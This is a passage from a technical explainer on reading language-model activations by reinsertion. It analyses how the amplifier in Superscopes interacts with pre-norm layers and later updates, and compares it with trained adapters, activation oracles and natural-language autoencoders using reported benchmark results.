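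The argument's opening claim, that the pre-MLP stream reads well without amplification, is also in some tension with the software display of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The caption reports partial and incorrect readings at α = 1 for both the pre-MLP stream and the MLP output, and correct readings for both after amplification. The display may concern a different layer from the first example. Even so, the pattern of a readable stream, an unreadable MLP output and a readable hidden state doesn't always hold for the paper's leading example, and r and m may differ only in degree.

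### The software and its automatic choice of amplifier

Jacobi and Niv released their implementation as open-source software. A user enters a prompt and selects a token and a range of source layers. The program describes the pre-MLP stream, the MLP output and the hidden state at each layer. The user can insert the vectors at layer 0 or at the layer they came from, and can have the program show the output for every amplifier or only the best one.

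The core of the method is easy to reproduce. The earlier pseudocode recorded the hidden state after layer l. To read the MLP output instead, we have to stop halfway through that layer:

```
function mlp_output(source, i, l):
    s = embed(tokenize(source))
    for k = 1 to l - 1:
        s = layer[k](s)
    r = s + attention[l](s)      # stream before the MLP
    return mlp[l](r)[i]          # what the MLP adds at position i

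m = mlp_output(source, i, l)
for α in 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15:
    print α, describe(α * m)
```

Here `attention` and `mlp` include the normalization before each block, and `describe` is the second half of the earlier function, which inserts the vector into the target prompt and generates an answer.

The loop produces six descriptions, and the user has to decide which to believe. The software's automatic option chooses with the same cosine score as the experiment, so the missing comparison text becomes a practical problem. If the score compares each output with a correct description of the person or work, the program needs that description before it can choose the amplifier. This is acceptable in a test on famous names, but it can't work for a vector whose meaning nobody knows yet, which is the situation the method was made for.

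If the score compares the output with the source prompt, the program can run on any text. But it will then tend to select descriptions that resemble the prompt, so we can no longer treat that resemblance as evidence about the vector. It would also tend to reject the most interesting readings, such as an intermediate conclusion that the text never states. This score also can't be used for an SAE direction or a weight, because neither has a source prompt.

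*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes Concept Lens, a method that checks descriptions of an activation against the activation itself, so it doesn't need a known answer. It uses the source context to propose descriptions, computes a vector from the text of each one, and measures how well that vector agrees with the original activation. The source text still influences which descriptions the method considers.

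For an unknown vector, the software's option to display every amplifier seems safest. A description that appears at only one of six values is less trustworthy than one that appears at several, although even a 

persistent description could reflect a tendency of the model rather than the vector.

### Open questions and a better-controlled test

Jacobi and Niv leave several problems for later work. One is reading the output of the attention block, which plain reinsertion also fails to read. They suspect its features overlap more densely than those of the MLP output, partly because several attention heads contribute to it. They also want a better way to choose the amplifier, and suggest there may be a more suitable "base" vector than the MLP output alone, comparable to the correction that the tuned lens learns. They also tried adding MLP outputs across several layers in one run, and hope others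 will find a way to make this more effective.

The suggestion about a base vector has since received a proper test, though not on MLP outputs. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* compares two maps at layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B:

f(h) = α · h

f(h) = α · h + b

Superscopes multiplies an internal vector by a number before putting it back into the model. Another method also adds a vector b, which is learned from examples and is the same for every input. In one experiment, the researchers trained both methods on directions from sparse autoencoders paired with existing labels, while the language model stayed frozen. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the words of the correct label a higher probability. With the vectors unchanged, the loss was 4.83. A learned multiplier reduced it to 4.54, which made each word of the label about 1.3 times as likely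 on average. The multiplier and b together reduced it to 1.79, which made each word about 21 times as likely as with the unchanged vectors.

That experiment used one multiplier for all vectors, whereas Jacobi and Niv choose one for each. A second comparison, closer to their procedure, gave every method six candidate descriptions per vector, with plain scaling using a different scale for each candidate. It also used separate random seeds for selecting a candidate and for reporting its score. This removes much of the advantage of repeated attempts. To score a description of an SAE feature, the researchers had a model write texts from the description and checked whether the feature activated on them.

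On one set of features, this happened for 30.1% of the texts written from plain scaling's descriptions. The rate was 36.6% for the existing labels, which an automatic method had written from examples of text that activates each feature, and 46.1% for the map with b, which was trained on other features from the same set. Plain scaling therefore recovers some of the meaning of these directions, but less than the existing labels do.

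Plain scaling did much worse on vectors for the topics of Wikipedia articles. The researchers made each vector by recording the hidden state for a prompt such as "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracting the average over topics. Like an MLP output, the result is a difference between two vectors. With six scales to choose from, plain scaling produced a description whose closest match was the correct topic in 1.3% of cases, and the correct topic was among the 100 closest in 17.2%. Adding a learned base vector, b, raised the first figure to 79.4%. Picking the exact topic from a large collection is harder than giving a description that fits a famous name, so these percentages aren't comparable with the successes in Superscopes. They suggest that multiplication alone is a poor way to read difference vectors and that adding a learned base vector can help a lot.

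Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on MLP outputs or published a replication of Superscopes. The second version of the preprint, from March 2025, appears to be the latest.

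## What multiplying a vector changes inside the model

Multiplying a vector strengthens all its features by the same factor, so a feature that was ten times as strong as another still is. Jacobi and Niv say amplification works by strengthening weak features, but it doesn't strengthen them relative to the others.

Interference between overlapping directions grows by the same factor as the vector, so a concept that was hidden by another stays hidden. In the earlier example, half of the measurement for "place in Britain" came from "royal title". Multiplying the vector by ten raises that measurement from 1.0 to 10, but half of it still comes from the title.

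The exception would be a model in which a vector's length carries its own information, but there is some evidence that length carries little, at least about grammar. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes probes that recover the grammatical links between words from the residual stream. The probes reached a peak score of 0.7755 when trained on the raw vectors and 0.7741 when trained on normalized vectors, which have lost their original length.

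So if amplification makes a feature stronger, it must be stronger relative to something outside the vector. The best candidate is what the later blocks add at the same position.

### What the later blocks receive

Most current language models normalize only the input of each block, a design called "pre-norm". The usual formula for layer normalization is

L(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If we multiply x by a positive number α, then x − μ and σ both become α times as large, and α cancels:

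L(αx) = L(x)

The same happens with RMSNorm, a common variant that doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but we can ignore it for now.

Suppose we replace the placeholder's vector with αv. The first attention block after the insertion receives L(αv), which equals L(v), so it computes the same attention weights and passes the same information to later tokens whether α is 1 or 1,000. The model removes the difference in length before it uses the vector. This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which v has little effect on the model because v is short.

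The attention block then adds an update u to the stream, and the position holds αv + u. The length of u doesn't depend on α, so the direction of the sum does. For example, let v have length 1 and let u have length 3 and be at right angles to v. The cosine between the sum and v is

cos = α / √(α² + 9)

This gives 0.32 at α = 1, 0.71 at α = 3, 0.95 at α = 9 and 0.97 at α = 12. The next block receives a vector that points mostly along u with no amplification (α = 1) and mostly along v at α = 9.

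The same reasoning applies to all the later blocks. Each normalizes its input, so dividing everything at the position by α would make no difference to it. The sum αv + u₁ + u₂ + … has the same direction as v + u₁/α + u₂/α + …, so multiplying the inserted vector by ten has the same effect as leaving it alone and shrinking every later update at that position to a tenth of its size. The size of α therefore determines how long v remains the main content of the position as it passes through the layers.

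This is derived from the architecture, not from a published finding about Superscopes, and nobody seems to have tested it there. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) make the closest published statement in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, a paper about training deeper models rather than reinserting vectors. They point out that two residual streams with similar directions but different lengths can receive similar updates, and that the same update barely affects the long one but can change the short one's direction a lot.

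If every later block adds another vector of length 3, at right angles to v and to all the other updates, the cosine after k updates is α / √(α² + 9k).

| α | Cosine after 1 update | Cosine after 20 updates | Updates until the cosine falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.07 | fewer than 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 27 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 48 |

The last column equals α²/3, so tripling the amplifier makes v last nine times as long. Each layer adds two updates, so an amplifier of 3 preserves v for a layer and a half, and an amplifier of 9 preserves it for more than thirteen layers.

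These figures depend heavily on the assumption of right angles. If all the updates pointed in the same direction as each other, their lengths would add up, and the cosine would fall to 0.5 after about 5 updates at α = 9 and 7 at α = 12. Updates can also point partly against v. Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). It was negative through much of the first half of the model, which they interpret as layers erasing what the stream contains. If the first update in our example removed 2 units along v, the position would hold −1 units of v at α = 1, the opposite of what we inserted, but +1 at α = 3.

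### Why an amplifier can be too low or too high

According to the derivation, an amplifier is too low when the later blocks replace most of v within a layer or two. The first of these blocks compute their updates partly from v, but also from the target prompt, and an MLP output on its own is an unusual input for them. The updates may therefore have little to do with what v represents. The model still completes its definition, with something like "Chemical Compound".

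A hidden state is less affected by this problem because it is longer. If an ordinary hidden state has length 10 in the units of our example, its cosine with itself after the first update is 0.96. A vector of length 1 needs an amplifier of about 10 to match that. Amplification may therefore help an MLP output by making it persist through updates about as well as a hidden state normally would.

If the amplifier α is too large, later blocks can hardly change the vector at the placeholder. In the limit, every later layer receives the same vector, L(v). This is also abnormal, because a late layer usually receives vectors that many earlier layers have changed. It could damage the description too, since the model may need those changes to produce it. For example, if v represents a film, the MLP blocks at the placeholder may have to add facts about the film before a later token can use them, and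 a very large α makes these additions too small to matter.

Multiplication doesn't change the vector's direction, so any distortion at very high α comes from what the later layers do with the vector. Beyond some value of α, the description should stop changing, because the position is already almost pure v. This would be easy to check by comparing descriptions at α = 1,000 and α = 10,000. If they still differed, the derivation would be missing something, perhaps rounding errors in the low-precision arithmetic that many models use.

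Another test would keep v in place without amplifying it. A researcher could insert v at α = 1 and insert it again after each of the next several layers, which would undo the updates at that position. If amplification helps because v lasts longer, repeated insertion should help too. If only amplification helped, there would have to be another explanation.

The derivation explains the "Alexander the Great" example less well, because that vector was a hidden state. One guess is that "Barack Obama" was due to the target prompt. Prompts of this kind often contain example descriptions of famous people or places, and attention can copy information from those examples to the placeholder's position. Tripling the hidden state would make that information weaker by comparison, which might be why "Barack Obama" disappeared. Running the same vector with different examples in the target prompt would test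 this.

### Vector lengths in real models

The lengths 1 and 3 in the example were arbitrary. In a real model, the lengths depend on the layer, because the residual stream vector gets longer as blocks add to it. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this growth in pre-norm models as nearly exponential. Csordás and colleagues found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B on ten math problems, while the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, each layer's output stayed at a similar size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, may be part of the reason, because it discourages later layers from producing outputs large enough to match the stream's growth.

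This means that α = 1 isn't always neutral. A hidden state from layer 20 is much longer than the vectors that layer 2 normally produces, so inserting it at layer 2 resembles amplification even without a multiplier. A hidden state from layer 2 is short compared with the vectors normally found at layer 20. The extra length of late vectors could be one reason why inserting them at early layers works fairly well without amplification, but it could also be because they pass through more of the model afterwards.

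An MLP output inserted at its own layer is probably about as long as the updates that follow it, since neighboring layers tend to have outputs of similar size. The ratio of one to three in our example may therefore be too low. If the vector and the update are equally long and at right angles, the cosine after one update is 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 9.

Lengths differ even more between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report the mean length of the residual stream at the layers they steered:

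| Model | Layer | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 1,577 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 35 |

This matters most for vectors scaled to length 1, as SAE decoder directions often are. With an amplifier of 12, such a direction is about a third as long as a typical vector in the Llama model but less than 1% as long as one in the Qwen model. The difference is probably smaller for MLP outputs, because a model with long residual stream vectors is likely to have long MLP outputs too. But the ratio between those two lengths may still differ between models, so an amplifier of 9 in one model isn't equivalent to 9 in another.

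The average length of a vector depends on which tokens are included. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figures cover all the tokens in the prompt, including the formatting tokens of the chat template. At the positions of the text that the Qwen model generated, the mean was only about 840. The vector at the first token of a text can be especially long. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found a 310-fold spike in the length of this vector at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and an 11-fold spike at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a single vector 310 times as long as the rest would make the mean about four times the typical length. Measuring at ordinary word positions therefore gives a better estimate of the usual length of a vector at the placeholder.

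### Models that differ from the standard design

The derivation assumes that the model normalizes before each block, that the blocks run one after another, and that the stream is a plain sum. Some models differ in ways that change what α does.

The mildest departure is to run a layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, as Pythia and GPT-J do. Both blocks then receive L(v) regardless of α, so α first makes a difference in the next layer.

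Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize the output of each block as well as its input. The derivation still holds, because the model adds the normalized output to a stream that it never normalizes. But the length of each update in these models depends mainly on a learned scale, so it should vary less from token to token.

The Gemma models also multiply each token's embedding by the square root of the vector's width before the first layer. In Gemma 2 2B, with a width of 2,304, this factor is 48. A researcher who replaces the embedding before that step unintentionally multiplies the vector by 48 in addition to α. Replacing it afterward inserts an unscaled vector where the model normally has a much longer one. Two implementations that insert at layer 0 with the same α could therefore produce very different results.

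Layer 0 is also where the small constant in the normalization could matter. If the constant is 10⁻⁶, it has a noticeable effect when a vector's typical coordinate is around 0.001. For an even shorter vector, the constant dominates the denominator and α no longer cancels, so amplifying the weak vector does strengthen the signal that the first block receives. This case is probably rare. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes that only token embeddings come close to being this short, because the stream grows from there.

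The original 2017 transformer used a "post-norm" design, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. In such a model, the first block after the insertion would receive αv at its full length, so α would affect that block directly. But the next normalization would return the stream to its usual length, and α would no longer protect v from later updates.

Some recent designs replace the plain sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, in which each layer uses attention to choose a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. *LayerRoPE* (2026) mentions Hyper-Connections, which split the stream into several parallel streams. We would have to work out the effect of α separately for each design.

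Figliolia and Millidge's architecture would provide a particularly clean test of this account. It multiplies each update by the current length of the stream, so a vector ten times as long receives updates ten times as large. The direction at the placeholder's position is then the same for every α, so amplification should not change the description. If amplification still improved readings in such a model, the account would be wrong.

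### Why descriptions can change suddenly

In a standard model, the direction at the placeholder turns smoothly toward v as α increases, but the description may not change smoothly with it. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as the last word. They recorded the vector at the last token after the first layer, moved in 50 even steps from one prompt's vector to the other's, and measured how much the model's final hidden state changed.

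For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights showed almost no jumps. The experiments covered OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but name Gemma as a notable exception.

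*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, a write-up of a 2025 research fellowship project, traces the effect to the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the MLP outputs constant along the path between two prompts, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalization, so they aren't a side effect of the cancellation described above. Each additional layer between the insertion and the output made the jump sharper.

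Increasing α moves the placeholder's vector along a similar path, from a direction dominated by the updates to one dominated by v. If plateaus occur along this path too, a description could stay wrong over a range of amplifiers and then abruptly become correct. The change from "Chemical Compound" to "Rock band" could be abrupt or gradual. Descriptions should also change more abruptly when the vector is inserted at an early layer, because more layers follow it.

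These results may not carry over to amplified vectors. The plateau experiments moved between two vectors that the model had produced itself, but an amplified MLP output has been altered from what the model produced. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that plateaus are less pronounced around artificial vectors built from SAE directions than around real ones. Nobody seems to have measured plateaus along α.

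Steering experiments are closer to amplification because they vary the strength of a single direction, though they add that direction to an existing vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 1.7B with a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding 1,000 units of the feature reduced this to zero. At 500 units, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A larger amount of the "disclaimer" direction therefore produced fewer disclaimers. Similarly, a description at a higher α may not contain more of what the vector represents.

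## Choosing the amplifier

Jacobi and Niv try the same short list of amplifiers, from 1 to 15, on every vector. The list can miss the useful range in another model or for another kind of vector. For SAE directions in Gemma 2B, for example, the best values were often between 30 and 50. Some researchers therefore search for a good amplifier for each vector, and others use vectors with known meanings to train one map that works for all vectors.

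### What happens at low and high values

*Self-explaining SAE features* generated descriptions of SAE decoder directions at 32 amplifiers between 0 and 200. At low values, the model gave many contradictory explanations of the same direction. At high values, it wrote definitions that fit almost anything, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific".

Both failures fit the derivation in the previous section, in which later blocks soon replace a vector with a low α and can add little to one with a very high α. When α is very high, the model may detect that the position contains something without identifying it.

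A generic definition is easy to recognize, but a wrong description produced at a low amplifier reads just like a correct one. A user who doesn't know the answer therefore has to read the descriptions at all 32 values and look for a pattern. The MATS team tried to automate this with three scores that, unlike the automatic selection in Superscopes, don't need a correct description for comparison.

### Three scores for ranking amplifiers

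The first score, self-similarity, measures how much of the inserted vector v reaches the place where the answer begins. The team inserts αv at layer 2, runs the prompt, and records the residual stream s(α) at the last prompt token after layer 16, near the end of the model. The score is

S(α) = cos(s(α), v)

The model starts its answer from the information at the last token, so some of v should appear there if the model has picked up the feature.

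However, S usually keeps rising after the descriptions have become generic, possibly because attention can copy a very strong vector to the last token even when the model can't interpret it. The height of the peak is more useful, since a low peak often means the method will fail on that feature at every amplifier. There are exceptions in both directions. A feature that the team reads as a reference from "the first" to "the second" had a low score, although both the meaning prompt and the repetition prompt captured some of it. A feature for "Sara" and "trace" had a high score, but both prompts failed.

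The team suggests that a cosine score above roughly 0.01 generally indicates a successful description. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2B, typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so 0.01 can't be a general standard. The team also found that typical scores differ between layers, so each layer needs its own threshold.

The second score is the entropy of the first token of the answer, which measures how uncertain the model is about it:

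H(α) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum is over all tokens t, and p(t) is the probability of t when αv is in the prompt. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. The team expected entropy to be low when the model had recognized something definite. Entropy often had a local minimum at an amplifier between 30 and 50, frequently where the description was best, and it rose again as the descriptions became generic.

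However, the lowest entropy overall was usually at a smaller amplifier, and sometimes at zero, where the prompt contains no information about the feature. A model can predict the start of a definition with high confidence even when the prompt gives it nothing to define. The team's theoretical argument for the score has the same weakness, because low entropy can indicate that the answers carry information about the features when averaged over many features, but not for each feature separately. The team calls the argument highly speculative and says readers can ignore it.

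The third score combines the other two. The team normalizes both, because their ranges are very different, and takes a weighted difference, which we can write as

C(α) = S̃(α) − w · H̃(α)

where the tildes mark normalized values and w is a weight. Some invented numbers with w = 1 show why this can work:

| α | Self-similarity | Entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
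| 40 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Self-similarity alone would select 150, where the description is generic, and entropy alone would select 10, where it is probably wrong. The combined score selects 40. According to the team, the combined score put the best amplifier among its top three much more often than either score alone. The team didn't tune the weight extensively and expects that a peak-finding algorithm might do better. They also tried comparing the answer with the one for an average token embedding, which behaved much like entropy, and classifier-free guidance, which brought no significant improvement.

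### How well the search works

The team tested the method on a larger scale with half of the features in an SAE for layer 6 of Gemma 2B. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features, already had a label for each one, which GPT-3.5 had written from examples of text that activates the feature. The team removed features with low peak self-similarity and had Llama 70B judge whether the new descriptions agreed with the labels. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 descriptions and about 54% with the top three by the combined score.

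These numbers are hard to interpret. The top three can't contain a correct description that is missing from the full list, so the small increase probably means Llama judged a long list of mostly wrong descriptions more harshly. Removing the features with low self-similarity also excluded many cases where the method was likely to fail.

The labels weren't a reliable standard either, so the team reread 100 randomly chosen features on which Llama had found a disagreement. They read them twice, once leniently and once strictly, because the method often gives the meaning of a word instead of the word, and only the lenient reading accepts that. For example, one feature activates most strongly on "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. The existing label identified the word, while the model's own description gave only its broader meaning.

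| Judgement | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's description is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the existing label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the right description isn't in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

On the lenient reading, the model produced a correct description for 68 of the features, and the existing label was correct for 44. On the strict reading, the counts were 59 and 60. The method was therefore better than these labels at giving the general meaning and about as good at giving the exact word. But a user who read only the top three descriptions would have missed a correct one for 5 to 10 of the features.

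Llama's judgements are also too harsh. In 35 to 39 of the 100 disagreements it reported, both descriptions were correct. If the same rate held for all the disagreements it reported, and it never wrongly reported agreement, the real agreement would be close to 70%.

All of this depends on the team's judgement, which they described in the comments as a "potentially very inaccurate" stand-in for the truth. They looked at text examples at different activation levels, but didn't test whether a description could predict where the feature would activate. One commenter had often seen features that seemed to represent a word but activated on only some of its occurrences.

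Another reader tried to make the choice of α matter less by changing the prompt. This reader took 5 to 10 passages that strongly activate a feature, replaced the activating word with the placeholder, and put them before the question. The model then named "compile" at every α from 10 to 100. The passages could account for this apparent improvement. One of them mentioned using web beacons to [blank] information about a reader's interaction with emails, and a model could guess "compile" from that without any vector. Running the same prompt with an unrelated vector would show how much the passages contribute.

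### Training a map on labelled vectors

Searching has to be repeated for each new vector. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* instead trains the map f once, on tens of thousands of labeled vectors, such as SAE directions. The researchers scale each vector to length 1, apply f, and insert the result at layer 0 in the prompt that asks for the meaning of a word. They then adjust f so that the frozen language model gives the known label a higher probability.

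As described earlier, a trained multiplier helped only a little and adding an offset b helped a lot. The researchers compared more flexible maps as well. These are the losses on features that weren't in the training data, for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Map | Trained numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 4.83 |
| αv | 1 | 4.54 |
| αv + b | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| αv + UVᵀv + b (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| UVᵀv + b (rank 4) | 37,000 | 2.00 |
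| Wv + b | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The term UVᵀv is a low-rank correction. At rank 64, Vᵀv consists of 64 dot products with v, which U maps to a vector that is added to αv. The correction lets the map change some directions more than others, whereas α scales them all equally. Ranks above 64 didn't improve the results further. A rank-4 correction works much better with αv (1.69) than without it (2.00), presumably because a rank-4 map alone keeps only four numbers computed from v.

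The offset accounts for about 85% of the best map's improvement. Its advantage over the trained multiplier α was even larger in Gemma 2 9B, where α reduced the loss by only 0.005 on one set of features and 0.024 on another, while adding the offset reduced it by more than 3.4 on both.

### Why the offset matters more than the multiplier

Normalization partly explains this. It cancels the scale α before the first block after the insertion, but not an offset b, because αv + b points in a different direction from v.

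With the offset, α also controls how much of the inserted vector comes from v and how much from b, starting with the first block. Suppose that b has length 5 and is at right angles to v, which has length 1. The cosine between αv + b and v is then 0.20 at α = 1, 0.71 at α = 5 and 0.97 at α = 20.

But b is the same for every feature, so it can't contain information about any particular one and can only affect what kind of answer the model gives. Two experiments support this. In one, the researchers inserted a vector of zeros, so that the map returned b alone. An adapter trained on SAE labels produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", which resembles a typical SAE label. One trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". These adapters can therefore write a fluent and quite specific description even when the inserted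 vector contains no information about a feature.

In the other experiment, the researchers converted the training labels to capital letters. When generating descriptions, they multiplied the vector by an extra factor s, so the map was sαv + b. They scored each description as before, by how often texts written from it activated the feature.

| s | Descriptions in capitals | Texts that activate the feature |
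|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At low values of s, b dominates, so the output has the right format but generic content. At high values, v dominates and the output loses the trained format. The content is best at intermediate values, where the model gets enough of both b and v.

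The loss counts every word of a label, so an offset can reduce it a great deal just by teaching the model to write in the style of SAE labels. The hit rates given earlier, which rose from 30.1% for plain scaling to 46.1% with the offset, are a better measure of how much the descriptions improved. The value of α that gives the lowest loss often doesn't give the most accurate descriptions.

The best value can also depend on what the description is for. For one feature of Llama 3.3 70B, s = 0.5 gave "Technical code documentation and explanatory text", and s = 2.1 gave a description of a variable in CMake, a program for building software. The broad description was better for recognizing which existing passages activate the feature, and the specific one was better for writing new passages that activate it. For 17 of the 20 features where these two uses conflicted most, the description that was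 best for writing new passages came from the larger value.

### Overfitting and transfer

The full matrix W can transform every direction separately, but on SAE features it largely memorized the training data. Its loss was 0.64 on the training features and 1.74 on new ones. On the vectors for Wikipedia topics, the same kind of matrix was the best map. For 93.7% of topics, at least one description across the six scales matched the correct topic more closely than any other.

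The matrix may have overfitted on SAE features because their directions use nearly all 4,096 dimensions of the space, while topic vectors vary mainly along about 200 directions. With so many directions and only tens of thousands of examples, the matrix can act like a lookup table. The number of labels doesn't seem to explain the difference. Each topic had about 17 labels and each SAE feature only one, but the matrix still overfitted when the researchers gave every SAE feature six labels, and it still worked when they gave every topic one.

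A simple map should transfer better to new kinds of vectors because it has little capacity to memorize, and it did transfer better on Llama 3.1 8B. In the first version of the paper, αv + b trained only on Wikipedia topics scored 41.1% and 49.7% on two sets of SAE features, compared with 23.4% and 34.7% for the full matrix. Adapters trained on topics also worked on ordinary hidden states in a test of two-step reasoning.

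The results are much less encouraging for Gemma 2 9B, where αv + b trained on Wikipedia topics scored 17.1% on SAE features, worse than the 28.5% for plain scaling. An adapter trained on SAE features scored 38.9%, about the same as the existing labels with paraphrases, but was nearly useless on topics. An offset learned from one kind of vector can therefore make readings of another kind worse, and an offset learned from SAE directions might not help with the MLP outputs that Superscopes was designed to read.

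Differences between layers matter less. A single adapter trained on SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than 32 separate adapters, one per layer, although it received no information about which layer a vector came from.

### A larger model and a difficult feature

The researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B. Every method had six candidate descriptions per feature, and the score was again the percentage of newly written texts that activated the feature.

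| Source of the six descriptions | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adapter | 71.4% | 69.7% |
| Existing label and five paraphrases | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Six copies of the existing label | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| Plain scaling | 49.1% | 48.1% |

The first version of the paper reported the highest of six scores. The later version uses one set of texts to choose a description and a new set to score it. With this change, the score for the six identical copies fell the most, as expected, because one copy can beat another only by luck.

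The adapter does better than the labels it learned from. This is possible because the errors in individual labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples, just as a line can be more accurate than the noisy points it is fitted to.

Feature 41101 of an SAE for the 8B model is a good example. Its existing label says that the assistant should complete a code snippet, a label it shares with 50 other features. Only 2% of the texts written from this label activated it. Plain scaling gave these results:

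| Scale | Description | Texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| 2 | A device or system that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% |

The trained adapter described the feature as code for event listeners and callback functions, which are parts of a program that run when something happens, such as a mouse click. Its description was much the same at all three scales, and 98 to 100% of the texts activated the feature.

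All three plain descriptions are fluent, and nothing in the first suggests that it is less trustworthy than the second. The description at scale 2 contained part of the right idea, since an event listener detects events, but it described a physical device instead of a program. A user could have recognized this only by already knowing the answer or testing the descriptions.

The researchers chose this example for the contrast between the existing label and the generated description. They examined 4,541 features in the same SAE that weren't in the training data. For 30 of these, no version of the existing label activated the feature in any of ten attempts, but a generated description activated it in all ten.

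### What this means for amplification alone

Plain scaling did worse than adapters trained on the same kind of vector, even with six scale values to choose from. This is evidence against the idea that a vector mainly needs to be stronger for the model to read it.

Amplification can work without any training or examples of text. On the 70B model, the best of six scales was nearly as good as the existing labels (48.1% against 50.0%). The correct information was often available to the model at some amplifier.

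The remaining difficulty is finding that amplifier. For an SAE feature, one can write texts from each description and keep the description whose texts activate the feature most often. An MLP output has no such detector for testing descriptions. The favorable results for plain scaling depend on this selection step, so they don't show that a user could pick the right reading of an MLP output from a list of six.

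### Retraining the reader

A more drastic option is to retrain the language model that writes the description. *LatentQA* trained it to answer questions about the hidden instructions a chatbot had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. *Activation Oracles*, from researchers at MATS, Truthful AI, Anthropic and several universities, added yes/no questions about texts and the task of predicting the words before or after the recorded vectors. Training used about a million examples but took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. On the earlier secret-word test, the retrained model, or oracle, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and used several layers at once, which raised the score on their own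 benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They say that their oracles still hallucinate frequently. An oracle can also answer some questions by reconstructing the original text from the vectors, which makes it hard to tell what it learned about the model's internal state. On a version of the secret-word test, accepting an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that requirement.

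*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to turn a vector into text and another to turn the text back into the vector. The main training phase needs no labelled answers, but the text has to contain enough information to reconstruct the vector. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the vectors. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims about the original text stayed substantial and roughly constant. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. Training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs for a 27-billion-parameter model. An adapter needs much less compute and leaves the reader identical to the model under study, so there is less room to learn plausible guesses. In a comparison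 in the adapter paper, a lightly retrained reader scored 62.3% on SAE features and the adapter 59.2%, while the adapter was slightly ahead on Wikipedia topics. Retraining may therefore add little when the task is to name a single direction. The main advantage of retraining is that the user can ask other questions about the vector.

### Starting from the length of ordinary vectors

Trained readers also need an amplifier, and their developers usually choose it by length. The readers in *Activation Oracles* add the recorded vector v to the placeholder's own vector x after the second layer:

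x′ = x + ‖x‖ · v / ‖v‖

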